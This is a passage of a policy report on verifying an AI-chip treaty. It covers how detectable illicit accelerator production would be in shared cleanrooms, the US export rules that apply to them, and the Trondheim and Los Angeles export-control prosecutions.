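A small run would use very little of Albany's capacity. Factories usually move 300 mm wafers in carriers of 25, so 10,000 wafers a year make 400 lots. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, one lot would yield about 27 working accelerator dies, more than the MIRI draft allows. An inspector could not rely on yearly wafer totals to reveal one extra lot.

Other people at the site would see parts of the work. Staff track each wafer through the line and load the masks, and the equipment makers' engineers maintain the machines. An accelerator is also easier to recognise than a small controller, because its die is almost as large as a standard EUV machine can print and much of its pattern is one arithmetic block repeated many times.

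But they might have no reason to report it. IBM develops AI hardware in Albany, so an experimental accelerator would be ordinary work there. If a treaty required every accelerator to contain a guarantee processor, a prototype without one might look normal to everyone except its designers. NY Creates also has to protect its tenants' intellectual property. As at Sandia, inspectors would need to see the masks.

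Thousands of accelerators would be much harder to hide. Making them would displace other tenants' research and require ordering tens of thousands of memory stacks and arranging the packaging. Suppliers would probably notice even if nobody at the facility complained. Equipment purchases also attract attention. Hess (2026), in *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research*, reported the arrival of parts of the ASML machine months before anyone could use it.

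The hardest project to detect would be one that the US government ordered. Sandia can limit such work to people with security clearances, but Albany depends on Japanese and Dutch companies as well as American ones. The government could close part of the site to foreign engineers, though their employers would know that something had changed. But Japan and the Netherlands are US allies, so China might doubt that they would report what they learned. *Technology Clusters and National Power* (Kersten, 2026) describes Albany as a strategic asset for US national security, which suggests that the US government would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors examine the site's masks.

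Simple controllers would be far easier to make without anyone noticing. Customers can already order their own designs at 65 nm, and a single wafer could hold more than 100,000 controllers even if each took up half a square millimetre. An order for them would look like any other small outside job.

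## US export-control law in a shared cleanroom

US export law can apply to the foreign engineers at Albany, and to foreign students in a university cleanroom, even if nothing they make leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover goods and know-how that have civilian uses but might also serve a military purpose. SLAC's *Export Controls*, guidance from a physics laboratory that Stanford runs for the government, lists three other sets of rules: the State Department's on weapons, the Energy Department's on nuclear technology, and the Treasury's on sanctions. SLAC expects the EAR to apply to its work most often, and the same is probably true of a university cleanroom.

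BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include sending or carrying an item out of the United States and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is known as a deemed export. Both happen in cleanrooms. "Technology" here means information, such as a drawing or a recipe, not the machine it describes.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and many exports need none. Items that the regulations cover but BIS's control list does not name are classed as EAR99. These usually need no licence unless they are going to a sanctioned country, a restricted organisation or a forbidden use.

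### Tools and the people who run them

BIS's control list includes many types of tool found in shared cleanrooms, but often only versions with particular features. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the list's entry for chip-making equipment.

| Tool | What puts it on the list | Where sending it needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
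| Molecular beam epitaxy machine, which grows crystals in a vacuum | Gas or solid sources | Many countries |
| Ion implanter | Special abilities, such as drawing a pattern directly with the beam | Many countries |
| Cobalt deposition machine | Plating wafers with cobalt or filling wiring with it | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China |
| Etcher that cuts straight down | Pulsed power, gas valves that switch in under 0.3 seconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separate temperature zones | All countries, with some exceptions |

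An implanter that only puts boron or arsenic into ordinary transistors has none of the features listed in this entry, but a less strict entry may cover it.

A university does not need an export licence to own a listed tool or to let a US citizen run it. Training a foreign student on the tool may require one, because the trainer passes on information. Cleanroom training generally involves reading specifications, discussing them, and practising under the guidance of someone who knows the technology. According to SLAC, any of these can count as a release of technology to a foreign person.

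The student can usually go ahead anyway because the regulations define "use" technology narrowly. The definition has six parts: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. SLAC says that information must cover substantially all six to count, so a manual that covers only operation, installation and maintenance does not. University of Minnesota's *Export Controls* similarly says that instructions for using or repairing a listed item generally do not count as controlled technology.

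The six-part threshold does not apply to "development" and "production" technology, the know-how for designing or building a tool. Even a few confidential drawings of a listed machine's insides could require a licence. BIS has also added a control on certain technology for use with immersion lithography machines, an advanced kind of 193 nm tool.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which the University of California runs for the government, gives the same practical answer but bases it on the fundamental research exclusion, which leaves publishable results outside export control. The six-part definition is the better explanation because, under a note to the exclusion, technology released to researchers so that they can do the research is not excluded, and that includes a tool maker's instructions.

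LBNL lists exceptions where a foreign user may need a licence, including some advanced encryption and a manufacturer's confidential information about a controlled machine. For example, the supercomputers at its NERSC computing centre come with confidential technology from their maker, Cray, which LBNL says foreign nationals cannot access without a licence. Weapons rules are stricter still, and SLAC warns that under them even the information needed to operate a device may be controlled.

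For these purposes, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green-card holder) or a person with protected status, such as asylum. BIS's *Deemed Exports* names universities among the typical users of deemed-export licences. The regulation treats a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would therefore count as Canadian under the EAR.

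### Results that anyone may publish

The fundamental research exclusion puts technology or software outside the EAR if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The current text of the exclusion is in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

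A sponsor may review a paper before publication to remove confidential information that the sponsor supplied, or to protect patent rights if this delays publication only temporarily. According to the University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information*, the work no longer counts as fundamental research if the sponsor can use the review to decide whether the results are published at all.

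If a university or company decides to keep the results secret, they come under the EAR from that point. They can qualify for the exclusion again once all the restrictions have ended.

The fundamental research exclusion covers only information and software. LBNL limits it to technical data, and SLAC says it does not extend to the physical items that researchers use or make. A group can therefore publish every step of a process and still need a licence to mail one of the resulting wafers.

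### A student, a start-up and a parcel

Suppose a doctoral student from China joins a US university project on gallium arsenide transistors. The group plans to publish everything, and the student will grow crystals in a molecular beam epitaxy machine, which is on the control list. The machine stays in the lab, so nobody exports it. Staff teach the student to operate it, but that training alone does not count as "use" technology. The recipes the group develops are results of fundamental research, so the student may learn them, write them up and take them home.

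That could change if the machine's maker sent the group confidential design drawings to help it modify the machine. Showing the drawings to the student might require a licence. Carrying a finished wafer to China in hand luggage might also require one. Students from countries under a full embargo are in a similar position while they are in the United States. Minnesota says it can host an Iranian student who has a visa, but that its laboratories could not analyse a sample the student sent after returning to Iran.

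Suppose a start-up rents time in the same cleanroom to make a motor controller and keeps the design secret. Because the company does not intend to publish the design, the exclusion does not apply and the design is subject to the EAR. There is no deemed export if only US persons see the design, but showing it to one of the company's foreign engineers is a deemed export, and whether that needs a licence depends on the technology and the engineer's nationality. An ordinary motor controller is likely to be EAR99, so the company would not need a licence for most nationalities.

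The university's own staff can create the same problem. A foreign technician who processes wafers for a remote user may see the layout or the customer's recipe. The University of California warns that a project may need a licence if a service agreement gives access to controlled technology or a confidentiality agreement covers it. Any part of the design disclosed in a published patent application would no longer be controlled, because the regulations treat that information as public.

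In the last case, a researcher posts a finished chip to a colleague in Germany. This is an export, however openly the researcher has published the design. SLAC requires staff to give each foreign shipment's export classification, customs code and value, and its export-control office decides whether it needs a licence before it goes. For a chip meant for AI, one test is its "total processing performance":

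TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second) × (bits per number)

The formula includes a factor of two because each step counts as two operations. The strictest AI-chip category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the chip's performance is high enough for its area. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. If MIT's nanotube processor completed one 16-bit operation in every cycle at 10 kHz, its TPP would be 0.00000016, or one 30-billionth of the 4,800 threshold.

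A research chip like MIT's could almost certainly be exported to Germany without a licence, but some chips are on the export-control list for reasons unrelated to AI, as in the Los Angeles prosecution described in the next section.

A laboratory that made a powerful accelerator would have more trouble exporting it to China than Nvidia has with some of its chips. Under a January rule, BIS (2026) considers exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips case by case, but only for models that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new chip from a laboratory would not qualify.

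### Universities on the Entity List

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the recipient as well as the country. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive some or all items under the EAR without a licence, including universities such as China's National University of Defense Technology. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Cadence, a chip-design software company, supplied that university through a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS said Cadence had reason to know that this was another name for the university. Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

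A university group that mails a few samples is less likely to spot an alias than Cadence, which had lawyers and a compliance department. Companies owned by a listed university are a related problem. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the change during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

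Researchers at a listed university can still read American papers, and the exclusion should normally cover openly published work with them, because such results are not subject to the EAR. The University of California cautions that some help, such as giving export-controlled information to a foreign military, may need a licence even if the information is public.

### The foundry rule

The rules aimed most directly at AI chips date from October 2022, when BIS began to require licences for exports of powerful chips to China. BIS tightened the rules several times, but a foundry still had to rely partly on what its customers said about their designs.

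The best-known failure involved TSMC. According to a letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own and passed them to Huawei. Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020, obtained millions of dies for its AI processors this way.

BIS responded with the foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025. It applies to what BIS calls front-end fabricators, meaning manufacturers of chips that another party designed, and to the companies that package and test the chips. Before exporting a logic chip, they must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip if it comes from a 16/14 nm or finer process, or if its transistors are non-planar, such as those with an upright fin as the channel. Under the original rule, they could overcome the presumption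 in three ways:

- A chip designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its conditions for temporary "authorised" status, certifies that the chip's performance is below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and certifies that the package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and gives the same certificate.

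For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS chose these measures because a foundry can check them. Contracts may stop the foundry from studying a customer's design file, and even with the file it may struggle to judge how the chip will perform. But it knows its own process node and the area of the die, and it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying that area by the process's transistor density. The estimate may be much too high, but if even that number is below the limit, the chip passes.

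A 7 nm process fits 100 million transistors on a square millimetre, so a die reaches the 30-billion-transistor limit at 300 square millimetres, and one the size of an H100 would be far over it. If density halves with each step back to an older node, a 14 nm die, two steps back, would need 1,200 square millimetres to reach the limit, which is more than a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Several 14 nm dies in one package could still exceed the limit, because it applies to the total number of transistors in the package.

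A shared cleanroom's manager could make the same calculation without knowing what a circuit does. A treaty could include this as an easy check for AI accelerators, but it would not help identify simple controllers, which have too few transistors to stand out.

The foundry rule's legal status was unclear for over a year. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. Miller & Chevalier judged that the foundry rule still applied. In August 2026 the committee chairman was still asking BIS to confirm this, in a letter that also said foundries appeared to be complying.

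On 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the foundry presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also narrows the ways some designers that are neither approved nor authorised can overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

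The November rule took effect immediately, though BIS is accepting comments until January. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December.

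### Whether a university cleanroom is a foundry

BIS's description of a front-end fabricator does not include a minimum size or a commercial purpose. A university that manufactures a customer's design, as RIT has done, would seem to fit it. A cleanroom where users fabricate their own designs themselves fits it poorly, since the laboratory supplies the tools and the designer is also the manufacturer. A cleanroom whose staff process wafers for remote users is somewhere in between, especially if the staff do only one or two steps.

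The presumption hardly affects ordinary university silicon, because the finest of the university CMOS processes described earlier is 0.5 micrometres, far coarser than 16/14 nm, and its transistors are flat. But the presumption also applies to non-planar transistors, apparently at any size. If a university made a logic circuit with a few hundred upright-fin transistors for a foreign company and wanted to ship it abroad, the rule, taken literally, would require the university to presume that the chip was a data-centre accelerator. Under the January 2025 version, the university could easily overcome this presumption by packaging the chip itself and certifying the transistor count. The November amendments may close that route for designers in some countries.

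Albany NanoTech is a more realistic case. The 65 nm process it advertises to customers falls outside the rule, but its 7 and 5 nm development work falls well within it. If NY Creates made a tenant's logic chip with a 7 or 5 nm process and exported it, the presumption would probably apply. IBM, the largest tenant, would have little difficulty because it is on BIS's lists of approved designers and approved packaging companies.

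### A chip that stays at home

All of these rules apply only when something crosses a border or a foreign person receives technology. Suppose a treaty required a proof check in every drone, and a US citizen made ten controllers without the check in a university cleanroom and installed them in drones in Ohio. That person would need no licence under today's export rules. Albany would also need no licence to make 16 accelerators for a data centre in New York, provided no foreign person received controlled technology along the way.

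BIS could not close this gap by adding another chip to its list. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and "in-country" transfers (changes of user or purpose within a foreign country rather than the United States).

The State Department's weapons regulations come closest to a domestic rule. A business that makes items on the US Munitions List, including chips custom-made for weapons, must register with the department even if it never exports. Registration identifies the manufacturer but does not approve each design, and the regulations exempt people who make such items only for experimental or scientific purposes. Sandia needs the government's authorisation for its chip work, but that is because the government owns the factory and buys the chips.

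The United States appears to have no general rule requiring approval to make a chip domestically for domestic use. Export law deliberately leaves this activity out because its purpose is to keep technology from foreign rivals. The same omission would be a large gap in a treaty on AI hardware, and the United States would probably need new legislation to carry out the MIRI draft's monitoring of chip production or a proof-check requirement.

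US export-control law reaches some chips made abroad more easily than chips made in the United States. In June 2026, BIS fined Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that its German subsidiaries supplied to Huawei. The sensors were made in Germany, but according to Miller & Chevalier, US rules applied because the plants used equipment derived from US technology and the buyer was Huawei.

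The gap in domestic oversight is only slightly smaller when the user is foreign. If a foreign student made the ten controllers, deemed-export rules would apply to any confidential technology the student received, but information about a simple controller is likely to be EAR99 or already public, as Stanford's CMOS instructions are. The rules would not require the student to tell anyone what the controllers were for.

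### Open laboratories and tighter screening

Universities can cite national policy to defend open access. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government is to control federally funded fundamental research by classifying it when national security requires control. According to *Contract Accord 7*, guidance from UIDP, a group of universities and companies that collaborate on research, the directive allows no restrictions on such research if it is unclassified, except those set by statute. The government, rather than the university, must therefore decide whether a subject is sensitive enough to classify.

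University cleanrooms also have a legal reason not to restrict who takes part in research. The University of Minnesota says work stops being fundamental research if a university accepts such limits. A cleanroom that excluded some nationalities from a project as a precaution could therefore bring the project's results under export control and have to guard them. The University of California forbids these limits in its research on grounds of academic freedom and non-discrimination. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which follows the same policy, generally refuses equipment that comes with restricted technology because some of its researchers could not use it.

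The argument for tighter screening starts from what people learn by working in a laboratory. University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the deemed-export rule exists because such work is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. A published recipe leaves out much of what a person learns by running it for a year, such as how a bad etch looks under the microscope. The regulations mostly do not control that skill, because operating a tool is only one part of "use" technology. Other countries also take laboratory access seriously, as the Trondheim conviction in the next section illustrates.

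This argument is stronger for some cleanrooms than for others. Barring foreign students from a 2-micrometre CMOS course would protect almost nothing, since industry moved past that process decades ago and the instructions are public. At Albany, engineers can learn things about 2 nm transistors that no paper contains. But much of that knowledge is confidential to IBM or the equipment makers, so the exclusion does not cover it and existing rules can apply. The hardest cases are new methods that a university group develops and intends to publish, such as better ways to make 2D transistors. Screening the group's students would delay the spread of such a method only until the paper came out.

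BIS plans more enforcement. It received an extra $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for $215 million more for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. More agents might catch more parcels sent to listed universities, but they would have no export offence to investigate if an American made an unsanctioned controller for use in the United States.

Asking users' nationality would not catch that case either. A cleanroom could instead ask every user, American or foreign, what their circuit is for and keep the mask layout on file. This need not restrict publication or turn anyone away, so it should be compatible with the exclusion. Companies would object to handing over confidential layouts, and staff would have to trust many of the answers, as TSMC did with Sophgo.

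## Two convictions: laboratory access in Trondheim and chip exports from Los Angeles

Courts in Norway and California have each convicted a university engineer of breaking export rules. The Norwegian case was about who could use a microscope, and the Californian one was about chips from a commercial manufacturer. Only the Californian conviction still stands. In November 2022, Oslo District Court sentenced a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim to eight months in prison, but an appeal court acquitted him 13 months later.

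### The Trondheim microscope

In late 2018 and early 2019, the professor, a German-Iranian whose name has never become public, hosted four Iranian doctoral students as guest researchers. He let them use a scanning electron microscope, which images a surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. The microscope was in NTNU's nanomechanics laboratory, where researchers can analyse metal alloys, according to Associated Press' *Norway Charges Professor With Violating Sanctions On Iran* (2021). It was a materials laboratory rather than a chip production line, and nobody accused the visitors of making a chip.

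Such microscopes have been on sale since the 1960s, and many shared cleanrooms have one. The rector of the University of Oslo called them the "knife and fork" of a materials laboratory. But *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that criticizes the prosecution, explains that engineers can also use the microscopes to study the aluminium alloys in centrifuges that enrich nuclear material.

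The professor had told senior staff at NTNU to expect three of the four visitors, according to Times Higher Education's *Norway jails researcher who let Iranians use microscope* (2022), but he had not mentioned the microscope, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Norwegian court convicts scientist who let Iranian students use microscope*. Senior staff found out by accident, when a colleague complained that the laboratory was too busy. They barred the professor from the laboratory, told the police and hired a law firm to investigate. The firm also faulted NTNU for having no clear rules on who could approve a visit or who would handle the practical arrangements.

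Police arrested the professor in December 2019, and prosecutors charged him in September 2021 with violating export controls and sanctions on Iran. They also accused him of helping with a computer intrusion, because one visitor had allegedly installed software that let him keep collecting data without a university login. Prosecutors asked for 18 months in prison, according to the Norwegian research magazine Forskerforum.

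The district court found that the professor might have helped Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The court took four months off his sentence because his department had "deficient routines", including a lack of clear controls on the microscope. By then NTNU had dismissed him and he was working at a university in Qatar.

### Why the appeal court acquitted him

The appeal court, Borgarting lagmannsrett, overturned the verdict on 8 December 2023 and cleared him of all charges, including computer intrusion. *Årsmelding 2023*, the court's annual report, summarises its reasons.

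Norway's general export-control regulations list goods and technology that need a licence. The court found that the technology in this case was not listed, and that the visitors had not learned anything they would need to develop a listed product. The regulations also cover unlisted services that could directly help a country build up its military. The court decided that knowing how to use a basic research tool was too remote from any military capability to be covered.

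The separate Iran regulations were a greater threat to the defence because they do list electron microscopes. The court accepted that the professor had given technical assistance by providing access and guidance. But information that anyone can obtain is exempt, and the court held that this covered how to use such a microscope. (Some accounts add that the work was exempt as basic research, but the court's summary mentions only the public-information exemption.)

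The acquittal would be less help to someone who taught a visitor a tool maker's confidential recipe. Instructions for an ordinary microscope are easy to find, but a cleanroom may have machines whose finer settings only the manufacturer and its customers know. The court also accepted that an individual, not just a university, can break the duty to apply for a licence.

The case had taken four years of the professor's life. It also showed how little attention NTNU had paid to the rules. A former colleague testified that he had given Iranian and Chinese researchers access to electron microscopes and training without ever applying for a licence, and that nobody at the university had raised a concern.

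### Norway's new rules

Norway has since rewritten its rules on what it used to call knowledge transfer. In August 2025 the foreign ministry (Utenriksdepartementet) amended the regulations and replaced its 2016 guidelines with *Veileder for eksport av teknologi* (2025). The regulations now refer to "technology", defined as specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods.

Norway had already set up an export-control agency, DEKSA, in January 2025. Since November 2024 it has also had a national control list that includes technology for producing advanced chips, so the rules now apply more directly to cleanrooms than they did when the professor's visitors arrived.

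Norway has the same six-part definition of "use" technology as the United States, and the ministry says that ordinary use of a listed instrument does not in itself need a licence. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the Trondheim case, students use listed instruments to study high-performance aluminium alloys that are also on the control list. Using the instruments needs no licence, but passing on technology for the alloys may need one, unless the work is basic research.

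To decide what counts as basic research, the ministry uses technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale from basic principles to a finished system:

| Level | Position of listed technology |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normally exempt as basic research |
| 3–4 | Decided case by case |
| 5–9 | No basic-research exemption |

A university team testing a new kind of transistor would often be at level 3 or 4, where researchers move from trying out a concept to validating it in a laboratory. The exemption is therefore least certain for much of the work in a research cleanroom. One project can also include work at several levels. In another of the ministry's examples, a soil-science project is at level 1, but a visiting researcher spends a fifth of the time improving a listed instrument. That work is at level 6 and may need a licence.

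Inside Norway, universities may now share technology from the two civilian lists without a licence if the recipient is a citizen of a NATO or European Economic Area country (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). This exemption would normally cover a German student on an advanced-chip project, but not a Chinese or Iranian one. The authorities can still require a licence for unlisted technology in exceptional cases, such as a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction. An intentional breach can bring up to five years in prison, and a negligent one up to two.

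The rules for Iranian visitors are still confusing. The ministry cites the acquittal and repeats the court's view that instructions for the microscope are public information. But Norway's higher-education directorate, HK-dir, tells universities always to seek a licence before an Iranian uses anything on the Iran list, and it gives the same type of microscope as an example of listed equipment (*Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, last edited February 2026). The government also amended the Iran regulations in August 2025 (Global Sanctions, *Norway amends Iran regulations*, 2025), so the court's ruling is about an earlier version. A cautious laboratory manager would probably follow the directorate.

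Many institutions have become much more cautious than the acquittal seems to require. According to testimony at the appeal, NTNU now does thorough background checks even on guest researchers. Norce, a large Norwegian research institute, stopped hiring people from China, Russia and Iran in 2023. HK-dir estimates that fewer than a tenth of research projects should apply for a licence and that about 2% are problematic, so a ban on whole nationalities will exclude many people whose work raises no export-control issue.

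None of this would help a laboratory learn what its Norwegian users are making. Norway does not count sharing technology with its own citizens as an export, even if they hold a second passport. A Norwegian who made an unsanctioned controller for use in Norway would seem to fall outside these rules, just as an American doing the same in the United States would fall outside US rules.

### The Los Angeles chips

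Yi-Chi Shih was an adjunct professor of electrical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In June 2019 a jury convicted him on all 18 counts of an indictment over chips he had sent to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electrical Engineer Convicted of Conspiring to Illegally Export to China Semiconductor Chips*.

The chips were monolithic microwave integrated circuits, which put the parts of a high-frequency radio circuit on a single chip. Missiles, fighter jets, radar and commercial products use such circuits. The ones in this case were wide-band, high-power versions from a US manufacturer whose customers included the Air Force, the Navy and DARPA.

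Shih's co-defendant, Kiet Ahn Mai, approached the manufacturer as a domestic customer who wanted custom chips for use only in the United States. This gave Mai access to the manufacturer's web portal, which Shih then used to get into its computer systems. Funding for the work came from China through Pullman Lane Productions, a Hollywood Hills company that Shih controlled. The chips went to Chengdu GaStone Technology, a Chinese company that was building its own factory for microwave chips. Shih was the company's president. Exporting the chips required a Commerce Department licence, and nobody applied for one.

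The chips came from a commercial manufacturer, not a university cleanroom. The department's announcement does not mention UCLA. It quotes an FBI official on people who steal technology "under the guise of research", but the buyers in the scheme it describes purchased the chips and hid where they would go.

Like TSMC with Sophgo, the manufacturer knew what it was making but had to rely on the customer's account of where the chips would go. Keeping the mask layouts would not have helped, because the manufacturer already had the design.

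Shih was first sentenced to 63 months and later to 85. The longer sentence rests on a guideline that sets a higher starting point for offenders who evade national-security controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-UCLA Professor Can’t Beat 85-Month Sentence for China Exports* (2024). Shih appealed and lost on 25 October 2024. In 2018, Mai had pleaded guilty to one count of smuggling.

### Who noticed, and how late

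| | Trondheim | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipients got | Access to a microscope and help in using it | Custom microwave chips |
| Where it came from | A university materials laboratory | A commercial chipmaker |
| First known warning | A colleague complained about a busy laboratory | The Commerce Department put the buyer on its Entity List in 2014 |
| Who investigated | The university, a law firm and the police | The FBI, export and tax investigators, and Canadian police |
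| Timing | Arrest about a year after the first use | Indictment in January 2018, over three years after the listing |
| Outcome | Acquittal on appeal | 85 months in prison |

The Justice Department does not say when the chips were shipped or what first led investigators to Shih, so the date of GaStone's listing is only a rough guide to how long detection took. The charges still came more than three years after the government publicly named Shih's company as a risk.

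Shih's scheme left much evidence outside the factory because it involved a supposed domestic customer, a web portal, payments through a shell company and shipments abroad. The jury also convicted him of filing a false tax return and lying to a government agency. Someone who made a similar chip in a shared cleanroom could do without the supposed customer and the portal. This is more plausible for microwave chips than for AI accelerators, since researchers already make high-frequency transistors in gallium nitride and similar materials at some university cleanrooms. An illegal export would still leave traces at the border and perhaps in a bank account, but if the chip stayed in the country, the cleanroom's records might be the only evidence.

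The Trondheim case shows how incomplete those records can be. NTNU's managers learned about the visitors' use of the microscope from a complaint about crowding. A login system like the NanoFab's would probably have given them the visitors' names much sooner, but it would not have shown which alloys the visitors were examining or why.

Crowding is also an unreliable warning, because it depends on how many other people want the machine. One batch of CMOS wafers takes about 240 hours of work by the earlier estimate, so colleagues at a small laboratory with a single etcher might well complain. But they would learn what was on the wafers only if someone then asked.

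### What the court record leaves out

Other prosecutions of academics in related fields have also failed. In September 2021, a US judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee. According to Thomas, of the American Institute of Physics, Hu was charged with failing to disclose work with a Chinese university, which might have made him ineligible for NASA funding. Another judge found the evidence against Sirous Asgari, an Iranian metallurgist, insufficient and stopped his trial, according to Iran Times (2020). Asgari was accused of stealing trade secrets from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, where a project funded by the US Navy was developing corrosion-resistant stainless steel.

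Of these four academics, only Shih still has a conviction, and only Shih's case involved finished chips that crossed a border. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference may be because exports of physical goods are easier to prove. A court can trace a chip to a buyer and check whether anyone had a licence to export it. It is much harder to prove that a visitor learned something controlled, or that a researcher meant harm by leaving a job off a form. Prosecutors continue to win cases about physical goods, and in July 2026 a jury convicted a Massachusetts man of conspiring to export electronic components to Iran, according to ABC News' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026).

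None of these cases involves a chip made illicitly in a university cleanroom. But there are only a handful of them, and a full search of court records might find one that does. Investigators may also have dealt with incidents that never reached a court.

Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that nobody had done it. If investigators have a probability *d* of detecting each incident, independently of the others, the chance that they miss all *N* incidents is

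(1 − d)ᴺ

The table gives the largest number of incidents that would still have at least a 5% chance of all going undetected.

| Chance of detecting each incident (assumed) | Incidents that could all go undetected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Neither case helps much in choosing a row, because both were detected. They show that detection is possible and can be slow or accidental, but the share of incidents detected also depends on how many were missed.

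An unsanctioned chip that stays in the country where it was made has almost no chance of leading to a prosecution today, because no treaty yet requires approval for such a chip and export law does not cover it. The court record would therefore probably look the same whether nobody or a hundred people had made such chips in university cleanrooms.
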